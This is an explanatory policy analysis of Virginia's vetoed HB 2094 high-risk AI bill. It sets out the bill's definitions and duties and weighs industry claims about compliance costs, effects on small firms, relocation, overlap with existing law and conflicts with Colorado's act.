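# Industry arguments for and against HB 2094, Virginia's vetoed high-risk AI bill

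## What HB 2094 would have required of businesses

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), known as HB 2094, would have placed duties on businesses that build or use artificial intelligence systems that decide such things as who gets an apartment, a loan or a job. The duties were meant to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. Virginia would have been the second state, after Colorado, with a broad law of this kind. The legislature narrowly passed the bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. Its sponsor, Democratic delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, had been a technology lawyer and senior counsel at AOL before she entered politics, according to ITIF (2026), the technology-policy think tank that later hired her.

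Trade associations objected that the bill would cost too much, repeat existing law and conflict with other states' rules. How far those objections hold depends a good deal on what the bill required and of whom. The bill was narrower on both points than it sounds in summary.

### Which systems and decisions it covered

The bill defined a developer as a business that built a high-risk AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new material risk of discrimination, and made it available to others in Virginia. It defined a deployer as a business that used such a system to make a consequential decision in the state. A business could be both, but the bill excused it from the developer's paperwork if it used its own system and did not supply it to any unaffiliated deployer.

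A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets housing, insurance, health care, a financial or lending service, education, access to employment or a legal service. The list also included marital status, parole and probation. The inclusion of parole and probation is puzzling because the bill's definition of a "person" excluded governments, which seem to be the only bodies that decide on parole. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a law firm's comparison with the Colorado statute, notes that the definition excluded decisions about cost and terms, so a landlord who used AI to set a bigger deposit would apparently have had no duties under the bill.

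The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Because the definition covered only unlawful discrimination, the bill would not have made any new kind of discrimination illegal. It would have required businesses to look for and guard against discrimination that was already illegal.

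HB 2094 defined an AI system as high-risk if it was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, be capable of changing the outcome, and serve as the "principal basis" for the decision. An output was the principal basis only where a business used it without human involvement (review, oversight, intervention) or "meaningful consideration by a human." A tool that was a "substantial factor" was therefore more or less one that decided alone, rather than one that helped a person decide.

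### A tenant-screening tool, with and without a person

Suppose a landlord in Richmond buys software that scores rental applicants using their application forms, credit files and eviction records. Under HB 2094, the software company would have been the "developer" and the landlord the "deployer." An applicant would have counted as a "consumer" if she already lived in Virginia, but not if she was moving from Maryland. Refusing to rent to her would have been a "consequential decision."

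In the first case, the company sells the tool to accept and reject applicants automatically, and the landlord's website rejects everyone who scores below 60 without anyone looking at the file. Because the score is the principal basis for the refusal, the system would have been high-risk under the bill, and both businesses would have had duties.

HB 2094 would not have restricted a business's ability to provide a service that a consumer specifically requested, or to take steps at the consumer's request before entering into a contract. A landlord or lender could have argued that a rental or loan application was such a request. If a court had agreed, the bill would have had little effect. But a court probably would not have read the exemption that broadly, because the bill required courts to construe exemptions narrowly and put the burden of proof on the business claiming one.

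Suppose a property manager reviews a rental applicant's software-generated score along with pay stubs and a reference from the last landlord, calls the reference, and turns the applicant down. Because a person gave the score meaningful consideration, it would not have been the principal basis for the decision under HB 2094. If the tool was built for this use, it would not have been high-risk, and neither the software company nor the landlord would have owed the applicant anything under the bill, even if the score tipped the manager's decision.

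The text is ambiguous about a manager who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation. "Without" one thing "or" another usually means that both are missing. On that reading, a click might count as human involvement and take the tool out of the bill's scope. If the lack of either is enough, the tool would still be covered. The second reading is stronger, because the word "meaningful" would have no effect under the first, but businesses would have had to guess.

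Consumer Reports (2025), the product-testing and advocacy nonprofit, told senators in a February 11 letter that it opposed the bill unless they amended it. It argued that companies would persuade themselves that AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A company that decided the bill did not cover it would disclose nothing, so an enforcer would have trouble finding out that it was wrong. Consumer Reports cited a New York City law with similar wording, under which Cornell researchers had found extremely low compliance. The Senate later rewrote parts of the bill but kept the principal-basis test in the final text.

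Screening companies do argue that landlords make the final decision. SafeRent made this argument when it asked a judge to dismiss a class action alleging that its scores were discriminatory, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The judge refused to dismiss the discrimination counts. The argument would have been a good one under HB 2094, at least where the landlords gave the scores real thought.

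The phrase "specifically intended" was also ambiguous, because the bill did not specify whose intention counted. The law firm Alston & Bird took it to mean the developer's intention, so a system sold for a harmless purpose might fall outside the bill even if a customer put it to a high-risk use. But the bill defined "substantial factor" to include "any use" of an AI output as the principal basis for a decision, which suggests that the customer's actual use matters. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have applied if a landlord based a decision solely on a score meant to be advisory. The vendor might also have claimed a separate exclusion for systems that perform "a preparatory task" to an assessment.

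### What developers and deployers had to do

Both kinds of business would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A business that carried out the more specific duties would have been presumed to have taken such care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

For the software company, those duties would have been mostly documentation. It would have had to give the landlord a statement covering the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and discrimination risks, the company's testing and steps to reduce those risks, and instructions for using and monitoring the tool. The statement had to be detailed enough for the landlord to complete an impact assessment from it. After a substantial modification, the company would have had 90 days to update its disclosures, none of which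 had to be made public.

Developers would also have had to make some AI-generated content, such as images and audio, identifiable with industry-standard or company-supplied tools. This requirement applied only to generative systems that were themselves high-risk, so it would not have covered an ordinary image generator. It also exempted text-only content and content unlikely to mislead a reasonable person.

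The landlord's list was longer:

- **Before using the tool:** adopt a risk management policy and program that sets out the principles, processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. Complete an impact assessment, a written record of the tool's purpose, data, outputs, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. A significant update to the tool called for a fresh assessment.
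- **On contact with the applicant:** give notice, in plain language, of what the system is for, which personal characteristics it measures and how, why they bear on the decision, and what part people play in it.
- **After a refusal:** state the principal reasons, including how far the AI system contributed and where its data came from. Offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where "technically reasonable and practicable."
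- **Throughout:** publish a summary of how the business manages discrimination risks, and keep the assessment records, raw test data included, until at least three years after the last use.

The screening example exposes gaps in two of these duties. A deployer had to give notice when it used the system "to interact with a consumer." An applicant typically deals with the landlord and never uses the software, as Consumer Reports pointed out, so she might not have been told about it beforehand. The deployer had to offer reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal only if the refusal relied on personal data she had not supplied herself. That condition covers credit files and eviction records but not a score computed from her own application form.

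### What softened the duties

Much of the bill set out ways for businesses to comply. It presumed that a system met its related requirements if the system conformed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Other nationally or internationally recognized frameworks also qualified, and conforming to part of one was enough for the corresponding part of the bill. A business could use one impact assessment for a set of comparable systems. It could also use an assessment it had already made under another law, if that assessment was reasonably similar in scope and effect.

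Businesses could withhold trade secrets and legally protected confidential information, even from the attorney general, as long as they disclosed that they were withholding something and on what basis. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that wrote to senators with the Consumer Federation of America, wanted legislators to tighten this exemption because only the attorney general could enforce the bill; a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

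The bill did not guarantee businesses time to cure a violation. Before suing, the attorney general had to consult the business on whether it could cure the violation. If it could, the attorney general could choose to grant 45 days to do so, after weighing factors such as the number of violations, the size of the business and the likely injury to the public. A business that discovered its own violation had a firmer defense, provided that it fixed the problem within 45 days, reported the fix, showed that it had mitigated any harm and complied with the bill's other requirements.

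HB 2094 would have imposed penalties of up to $1,000 for a violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, plus attorney fees and costs. Each violation would have counted separately, and Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, warned that the total could grow quickly when a system affects many people. The bill did not define what counted as a single violation. If each applicant who received no statement of reasons counted as one, a landlord who refused 200 people without giving one would have faced up to $200,000 in penalties, or up to $2 million if the violations were willful.

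### Who was outside the bill

Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders, along with their affiliates and service providers, would have satisfied the bill automatically if they were subject to a regulator with published guidance or rules on high-risk AI. This would have applied whether or not they followed the guidance or rules. Insurers would have been exempt if the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's insurance regulator, supervised them and could examine them for unfair discrimination. The bill also exempted telehealth providers, as well as organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, when a clinician had to act on the AI's recommendation or when the use was administrative.

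Under HB 2094, nineteen listed technologies would never have counted as high-risk. Some, such as calculators and spell-checkers, seem to have been listed for reassurance. The more substantive exemptions covered cybersecurity tools, autonomous vehicles, anti-fraud software without facial recognition, and chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations under a policy against discriminatory content.

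Lawyers disagreed about how far the bill applied to employment. It counted "access to employment" among consequential decisions, yet its definition of a consumer excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context." WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) called this a carve-out for employers. Ogletree Deakins read the exclusion more narrowly, as applying to an employee whose productivity the company tracks by software but not to a job applicant, who is acting for herself. The narrower reading is more convincing because the broader one would have left the words "access to employment" with almost nothing to apply to.

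Because the bill exempted many regulated industries, the businesses it most clearly covered were landlords, private schools and colleges, companies hiring staff, and the firms that sell software to them. It did not exempt small businesses. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the bill set no revenue threshold, and it did not include anything like Colorado's partial relief for deployers with fewer than fifty employees. The size of a business mattered only when the attorney general was deciding whether to allow it time to fix a violation.

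### From filing to passage

Maldonado filed the bill on January 7, 2025, according to the official history in *HB2094* (2025), a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The House technology committee approved it 12–10 on January 27, the appropriations committee approved it by the same margin four days later, and the full House passed it 51–47 on February 4. A Senate committee then replaced the text with its own version, which the Senate passed 21–19 on February 19 and the House accepted 52–46 the next day. The duties in that version would have begun on July 1, 2026.

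## Whether compliance would have cost too much and driven AI firms away

Opponents' economic argument was that complying with HB 2094 would be expensive, that small firms would struggle most with the expense, and that firms would therefore build and invest in other states. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a costly law might burden firms of every size equally, and a law that hurts small firms might not necessarily make them move.

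### What compliance would have cost

The largest estimate came from Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition backed by dozens of technology companies. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in an op-ed for the Virginia news site Cardinal News that compliance could cost "Virginia's AI stakeholders" $290 million. CIO Dive, a trade publication, dated the coalition's analysis to February 2025 and reported that the cost would fall on "AI innovators." Those may be different groups, since a landlord who uses screening software is arguably a stakeholder but would not usually be called an innovator. Kovacevich did not say how many businesses the figure covered, what compliance work it included or whether the cost would recur every year. The analysis does not seem to be readily available, so its method is unknown.

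Kovacevich added that each model update would trigger further costs, which overstates what the bill required. A developer would have had to revise its disclosures only after a deliberate change that created a new material risk of discrimination. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that this test excluded changes a system makes through its normal learning. Routine updates would mostly have cost nothing, though a significant update would have required the deployer to complete a new impact assessment.

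After the veto, law firms repeated an estimate about one-tenth as large. Ogletree Deakins, in National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), credited unnamed "industry analysts" with estimating that compliance would cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Jackson Lewis put the same figure within its summary of the veto message in National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), so a reader would naturally take it for the governor's own. But Youngkin's message, published as *Governor's Veto* (2025), contains no dollar figure.

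Neither law firm explained why the $290 million and $30 million figures differ. Someone may have misplaced a decimal point, since a tenth of $290 million is $29 million, or "nearly $30 million." Or the smaller figure may cover only developers, and the larger one both developers and deployers. Until someone produces a source for the $30 million figure, it should not count as a second, independent estimate.

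The third estimate, a cost per business, comes from the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's press release *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025). Policy director Caleb Taylor put the cost at $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and said that large corporations might face more than $10 million. He gave no source or method, and he was describing the House's version of the bill, three weeks before the Senate passed its rewritten text.

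The estimates can be compared only very roughly. A total of $290 million would cover 580 businesses at $500,000 each, or 29,000 at $10,000 each. But this calculation combines figures from two organizations that may not measure the same thing, and one figure is annual while the other may not be. The $290 million is also about 17% of the $1.71 billion at which Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector, which would be a very heavy burden, whereas $30 million would be less than 2%. These percentages are even less reliable, because many of the businesses that would have paid, such as landlords and private colleges, are not in the AI sector, and Kovacevich did not say whether "worth" meant yearly revenue or something else.

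California offers a better comparison because economists there published their assumptions. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) examined the official cost estimate for state privacy rules with duties broadly similar to HB 2094's. The economists assumed that a business would spend 120 hours on a risk assessment in the first year, at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, for a cost of $6,768. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

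Together, those duties would have cost a business about $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year and $4,000 to $12,000 a year after that. $290 million would pay for roughly 7,300 to 10,100 businesses to comply in the first year, and $30 million would pay for about 760 to 1,050. The bill could have covered thousands of businesses, given how many landlords and employers use screening software. But a business could have avoided most of the cost by having a person seriously consider each score, and many presumably would have.

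The California figures could easily be too low for a small firm. Rinehart objected that they assume a business does the work with its own staff. Hiring an outside consultant at $148 an hour would bring the risk assessment to $17,760. At $395 an hour, his rate for contract engineers, the work on automated decisions would cost between $94,800 and $142,200. The figures are also an imperfect guide to the cost of HB 2094, because California requires businesses to let consumers opt out of automated decisions, while the Virginia bill would have required them to give reasons for decisions and allow appeals.

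Rinehart also asked chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the first-year risk assessment, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. These answers are weak evidence about real companies, and Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic." Even the official total for risk assessments ranged from $89 million to $354 million, depending only on whether a quarter or all of the businesses under California's privacy law had to do them. Any total for HB 2094 would be similarly uncertain, since lawyers could not agree on which systems it covered. A first-year cost in the tens of thousands of dollars for a typical covered business seems reasonable, but the $290 million total is much harder to believe without seeing how it was calculated.

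The only official cost estimate for HB 2094 covered the state's spending, not what businesses would have paid. The Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that enforcement would cost $425,475 a year from fiscal 2027, enough for two assistant attorneys general and a senior paralegal or investigator. Opponents cited this estimate. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025), a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute, predicted that the state would need far more staff as AI spread. He also complained that no state agency had studied the bill's effect on businesses. That was a fair criticism of the legislature, but it also meant that no official study supported the opponents' figures.

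### Whether small firms would have carried the heaviest load

Much of the cost of complying with HB 2094 would have been fixed. An impact assessment takes about as long for a landlord with 50 applicants as for one with 50,000, so the small landlord pays far more per decision. Youngkin made a similar point, writing that the bill was especially onerous for "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments."

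The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's main business lobby, correctly told the governor that HB 2094 gave small businesses no explicit relief, unlike Virginia's consumer data protection law. In a January letter to legislators, the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw had also objected that the bill did not adequately protect small businesses acting in good faith from liability. The final text partly addressed that objection with a presumption of reasonable care and a defense for violations a business discovers itself.

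The Chamber's survey figures add little. Citing a national report from 2023, it said that 98% of small businesses use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled" and that almost three-quarters think limiting their access to AI would harm their growth. A category that broad could include spell-checkers, which HB 2094 expressly exempted, and the bill did not ban any tool. The Chamber's claim that many small companies already avoid AI because of legal and compliance worries is stronger. A shop owner who cannot tell whether a law covers her hiring software may drop it rather than pay a lawyer to find out, and the bill's vague terms would have left many owners unsure.

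In its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), the R Street Institute warned of a "crushing blow" to small businesses and startups, partly because it expected frivolous lawsuits. The fear of lawsuits was misplaced, at least for those under the bill itself, because only the attorney general could have brought them.

How much the bill's softer provisions would have helped depends on the firm. Suppose ten people in Roanoke build a tenant-screening tool and sell it to landlords. They could have used several provisions cheaply:

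- **The NIST framework.** It is free, and following even part of it would have counted toward compliance. The startup would still have had to spend staff time on testing and documentation.
- **Trade-secret protection.** A short notice would have been enough to keep the startup's source code and similar secrets private.
- **The limits on who counted as a developer.** If the startup only adjusted another company's system, it might have escaped the developer's duties altogether, since Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that the final bill made such a firm less likely to qualify.
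- **Human review.** The startup could have designed and sold its tool as advice for a landlord who makes the decision, which would have taken the tool out of the bill. That would not have suited a startup whose selling point was that nobody has to read the file.

Other provisions would have helped a small firm less. The alternative to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, is a highly technical document of about fifty pages. A business could have reused an assessment made under another law, but a firm too small to be covered by the data protection law might not have had one. The defense for violations that a firm discovered itself would have favored firms that could afford to monitor their systems.

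The startup also could not have counted on having time to fix a mistake. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* correctly describes the bill's 45-day correction period as discretionary, although the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) reported that violators would have 45 days to correct any problems.

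The small-business objection is stronger for deployers, the startup's customers, than for the startup itself. CSIS counts three main obligations for deployers under HB 2094 and two for developers, and deployers are often small organizations with little technical knowledge. CSIS gives the example of a public school working through the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The bill excluded governments, so it would not have covered a public school, but it would have covered a private school or a landlord with a dozen apartments. CSIS recommended simpler compliance rules for deployers.

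Even the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, thought the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers, although it considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice. Andrews reported this view in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, written for a privacy professionals' association.

Some opponents went further and argued that the bill would benefit large technology companies because their smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Kovacevich wrote that Nvidia or Google might barely notice the expense. ALEC Action (2025), a conservative advocacy group, used the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's term "Little Tech" for the companies it said would suffer.

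The fixed costs make this plausible, but Nvidia and Google are odd examples because making chips or general-purpose models would not by itself have triggered the bill's duties for high-risk systems. The Roanoke startup's main rivals would have been large screening companies with the same duties and more staff to carry them out.

The advantage would have been clearer in lending, where a new lender without a bank's regulator might have had to do all the work that the bill excused banks from doing. But a startup that sold software to a bank could have shared the bank's exemption.

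Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a Senate committee that they supported the amended bill, according to Andrews. Neither obviously competes with small AI firms, so their support is only weak evidence that incumbents expected to gain from the bill.

### Whether firms would have left Virginia

Kovacevich warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town." The Virginia Institute for Public Policy said that Indiana, Tennessee and Minnesota were trying to attract AI investment. It said Virginia also risked losing its data centers, which the institute credited with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of the state's annual economic output. But running a data center would not have made a company a developer or deployer under HB 2094. The data-center claim therefore depends on AI companies leaving the state and data centers leaving as a result.

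A bigger problem for the relocation argument is that the bill's duties depended on where a company sold or used its system, not on where it was based. The Roanoke startup would have had the same duties after moving to Nashville if it kept selling to Virginia landlords, who could not move their apartment buildings. It would have had no duties if it had stayed in Roanoke but sold only in Tennessee.

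A more realistic worry is that companies could have stopped selling in Virginia, which fits Youngkin's warning that the bill would harm "the availability of innovative technology" in the state. A small vendor with three Virginia customers might have decided that serving them was not worth the paperwork. Investors might also have avoided a state they thought was hostile to AI, whatever the bill required, but opponents offered no evidence about how investors would react.

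R Street relied on Europe for its evidence. Thierer told legislators that European technology laws had "decimated" innovation and investment. He said that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and only two were European, and that scholars had called the European Union the "biggest loser" in the technology race. The source he cites for that phrase dates from spring 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. The other main law he blames, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were already far ahead of any European rival. European rules may have widened the gap, but Thierer's evidence cannot show that the rules caused it.

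The comparison also depends on HB 2094 being similar to European law, and CSIS found the similarity mostly superficial. The drafters borrowed parts of the EU's AI Act, including four tests for deciding that a system is not high-risk and much of the rule on labeling AI-generated content. But the Virginia bill ran to about 6,000 words, compared with almost 90,000 for the AI Act. Under the AI Act, a company with ten high-risk systems must make each one meet technical requirements for logging, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. HB 2094 regulated the company's conduct and set no technical standards for its products.

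The EU can also fine a company up to €15 million for breaching its high-risk duties, while Virginia's maximum would have been $10,000 per willful violation, although Virginia's penalties could have multiplied with the number of people affected. European authorities can also inspect a company's premises unannounced and pull a system from the market. Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*, another law firm's analysis, likewise judged the bill less burdensome than the AI Act. The final bill did not require any permits, so Thierer's warning of a "highly politicized permitting process" does not fit it.

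CSIS found two ways HB 2094 could have been harder on businesses than European law. The bill's definition of an AI system did not mention varying levels of autonomy, so it might have covered decades-old software. The bill also gave deployers a larger share of the compliance work.

Supporters replied that rules and growth were compatible. Renee Ding, who manages a fund for Democratic candidates, wrote in Cardinal News that the industry's figures "border on fraud" and that the bill was narrow enough to let technology companies grow safely. She offered no alternative figures and no evidence of fraud. The Transparency Coalition argued more specifically that companies would know what they had to do because the bill named the NIST and ISO standards. Naming the standards would have helped a company that knew the bill covered it, but would have been less useful to one unsure whether a click on "confirm"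 counted as human involvement.

There is very little direct evidence that firms relocate because of laws like this. The letters and testimony from the U.S. Chamber, R Street and ALEC Action name no company that had left Colorado or planned to leave Virginia. The job losses that the Chamber later publicized are projections from economic models. Colorado's act would have provided a test, but the legislature repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the replacement, so evidence of how they respond to it will not be available for some time.

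## Whether existing law was enough and whether the bill would add to a patchwork

Opponents argued that HB 2094 would duplicate existing laws, making it wasteful even if compliance cost little. They also said its terms were too vague to follow and that it would give companies another set of state rules to reconcile. Some of these objections conflict with each other, and some concern wording that legislators removed before the bill passed.

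### Whether existing law already covered the problem

In a January 27 letter to a House subcommittee, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) proposed that legislators first establish which uses of AI existing law covers, then look for gaps, and then write rules to fill them. Jordan Crenshaw, who signed the letter, called the bill's goal "laudable" but wrote that, as far as the Chamber knew, nobody had looked for the gaps. He also wanted time to check whether the bill's rules on liability and impact assessments conflicted with Virginia law.

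Crenshaw named no statute that conflicted with the bill or made it unnecessary. But Thierer, testifying for R Street the same day, pointed to Virginia's laws against discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, and to its consumer protection law. He concluded that any algorithmic discrimination "that might be identified" is "already flatly illegal."

The Virginia Human Rights Act, which covers employment and public accommodations, is one such law. The Senate committee's February 12 draft of HB 2094 ruled out any reading of the bill that would impose a duty harmful to people's rights under that act. The older law would therefore have prevailed in at least some of the conflicts that worried Crenshaw.

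Thierer was right that the discrimination was already illegal, since the bill's definition covered only unlawful discrimination. The SafeRent class action suggests that renters can use existing law against a scoring company. His argument is weaker on how discrimination "might be identified," because an applicant whom software rejects usually sees only the rejection. To bring a claim, she has to find out that a score existed and show that it disfavored people like her, but the landlord and the software company hold nearly all the evidence.

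Discrimination law mostly acts after someone has lost an apartment or a job. HB 2094 would have required a software company to document known discrimination risks before selling a tool, and a landlord to assess them before using it. Consumer Reports (2025) argued that people need to know how companies make decisions about them to use the rights they already have.

The bill required a developer to describe how it had evaluated its system for performance and for "mitigation of algorithmic discrimination." This implies some evaluation, but the bill didn't specify any. Consumer Reports wanted it to require testing for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others, and to ban the sale of tools that failed the test without justification. The Senate committee's draft included neither provision.

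Thierer also objected that the bill addressed "speculative future harms" from technologies not yet in wide use. On the same day, Crenshaw told the same subcommittee that businesses had used AI-enabled tools for decades. Consumer Reports gave examples from products already in use. One résumé-screening program treated playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance, and another product gave high marks for English to answers spoken entirely in German. The first could easily involve sex discrimination, while the second is mainly a failure of accuracy.

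Consumer Reports also worried about overlap with existing law, because a company might comply with HB 2094 and still violate employment discrimination law. That could confuse juries and lead courts to weaken the older statutes. The bill limited the risk of confusing juries, because its presumption of reasonable care applied only when the attorney general sued under the bill itself. A worker suing under another law would not have had to overcome it. The risk that judges would apply the bill's softer standard to the older statutes is harder to rule out.

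ALEC Action wanted Virginia to rely on existing law and to copy parts of Utah's approach. Utah's AI Learning Laboratory inspired ALEC's model law. Under that model, a similar body would study AI policy, look for rules that block innovation and evaluate proposed regulations before legislators act on them. Startups could sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" that make it easier to test products in a controlled setting. Thierer also recommended Utah's program.

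A laboratory like this would help a company that thinks a rule is blocking it, but it would do little for a rejected renter until its research led to a new rule. Virginia could also have had both the laboratory and the bill, since the Senate committee's draft exempted systems that companies used only for pre-deployment work in a government-supervised test environment, or "sandbox."

### Whether Virginia should have studied the question first

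The Chamber's request for a review was reasonable, though legislators already had a state report to draw on. The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out that November, two months before Maldonado filed the bill. The commission's task was to recommend how Virginia should regulate AI, and its report covers the technology's benefits and risks, federal policy, and other states' policies. That survey is useful, but it doesn't replace a review of Virginia's code to find out what a rejected applicant can already do.

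In 2026 the legislature ordered a review closer to what the Chamber had asked for. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC, 2026) had to review other states' AI laws and identify areas outside government that might need state regulation. In its report of October 13, 2026, the commission called for more expertise in writing AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*). It also found that the state had unclear AI rules and no guidance on assessing risk (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

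The call for expertise supports the Chamber's view that legislators needed to know more before acting. The finding about unclear rules casts some doubt on ALEC Action's praise for Youngkin's executive order on state agencies' use of AI as part of a "consistent and principled" approach. The finding is less relevant to HB 2094, because the bill did not cover government agencies.

The review did not persuade everyone that existing law was enough. On the day JLARC reported, Delegate Cliff Hayes said Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia also told Dickens they expected action in the 2027 session.

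### Whether the terms were too vague or too narrow

Thierer called terms such as "consequential decisions," "substantial factors" and "high-risk" "remarkably ambiguous." ALEC Action said the definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning or algorithms in some way. Consumer Reports made the opposite complaint, that companies could escape the bill by marketing their tools as "assisting" a decision. EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America agreed that the bill's scope was too narrow.

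Critics of the bill were responding to different drafts. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), as Maldonado filed it on January 7, defined a "distributor" as a business other than the developer that makes an AI system available in the market. Thierer complained on January 27 that lawyers would argue over that term. His objection was fair to the filed bill, but a House committee's rewrite dated the same day dropped the term. The rewrite kept a related category, "integrator," for companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own software. The Senate committee's February 12 draft dropped that category as well.

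His warning about a "permitting process" does not fit the final bill. The closest provision was perhaps in the House rewrite, which would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care only if an auditor identified by the attorney general had examined the system. That could have given the state some influence over who did the audits, but a business could still have used its system without an audit. The Senate committee removed the audit condition.

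Thierer also objected to language about releasing only products that are "in the public interest." In the Senate committee's draft, that phrase appears in exemptions for research and public health, which would have freed businesses from duties.

The critics also missed limits that did not change between drafts. The filed bill, the House rewrite and the Senate draft all limited high-risk systems to those "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one, and all defined a substantial factor using the "principal basis" test. Thierer discussed neither phrase. ALEC Action, writing after the bill had passed, listed "substantial factor" as overly broad without mentioning the test that narrowed it.

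Those words make ALEC Action's claim very hard to defend. A program that recommends films might have been an "AI system" under the bill, but choosing a film is not a consequential decision. Even software that ranks résumés would generally have fallen outside the bill if a recruiter considered the rankings carefully. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) describes the bill's wording as more industry-friendly than Colorado's.

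The complaint that the bill was vague is much stronger. The bill left unclear whose intention mattered and whether quickly clicking "confirm" counted as human involvement. Consumer Reports also found a problem with the exclusion for a "narrow procedural task," which the bill did not define. A company might have argued that scoring résumés or housing applications qualified. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next* identifies other possible loopholes, such as the protection for internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer."

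The bill could be both vague and narrow. A cautious landlord might have paid for an impact assessment that the bill did not require, which is the kind of cost that worried business groups. A less cautious landlord might have decided that the bill did not apply and told nobody, which is the kind of evasion that worried consumer groups.

Consumer Reports proposed deleting "specifically intended" and covering any AI output that "assists" a decision and could change its outcome. This would have made the rule clearer by settling most of the questions about intention and human review, but it would also have covered many more businesses, so companies would probably have liked it less.

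Besides changes to the definitions, EPIC asked legislators to prohibit discriminatory AI tools outright, protect workers as well as consumers, drop the presumption of reasonable care and let injured people sue. It also objected that a company could refuse an appeal it thought was not in the consumer's "best interest." EPIC's changes would have strengthened the bill, but they would also have intensified most of the industry's objections.

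### Whether companies could have followed Virginia's and Colorado's laws together

"Patchwork" can mean that state laws impose different duties, that they require duplicate paperwork, or simply that there are many. Different duties are the most serious problem, because a company may have to change its product or procedures for each state. Colorado's 2024 AI act is the best comparison, since it was the only broad law of this kind when HB 2094 passed.

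| Deployer's duty | Colorado's 2024 act | HB 2094 | Could one program serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management program | Based on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Based on the same standards | Largely |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Before first use, and before using a significant update | Yes, if the company met the earlier deadline each time |
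| Notice to the consumer | Whenever the system makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | When the system interacts with the consumer, with more detail about how it works | Yes, using Colorado's timing and adding Virginia's details |

Companies covered by both HB 2094 and Colorado's act would not have had to do the paperwork twice, because HB 2094 accepted comparable assessments made under other laws and Colorado's act had much the same rule. Colorado's act also covered any AI system whose output assisted a decision and could change it, so most systems that met Virginia's narrower test would already have been covered in Colorado. CSIS adds that Colorado's act had only two of the four general exclusions in Virginia's bill.

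A company operating in both states would still have had to check the details, answer to two attorneys general and follow any later amendments. But Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, argued that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws." If so, a weaker second law adds fairly little. HB 2094 would have changed more for a business operating only in Virginia, but that business would not have faced a patchwork.

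Crenshaw and Richards wrote that state legislators introduced over 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025, but that number is poor evidence of the burden on companies. Most bills do not become law, and a landlord does not need a compliance program for a law on deepfakes. Crenshaw and Richards also wanted states to keep enforcing their own consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. Those laws also differ from state to state, so relying on existing law would not have given companies a uniform rule.

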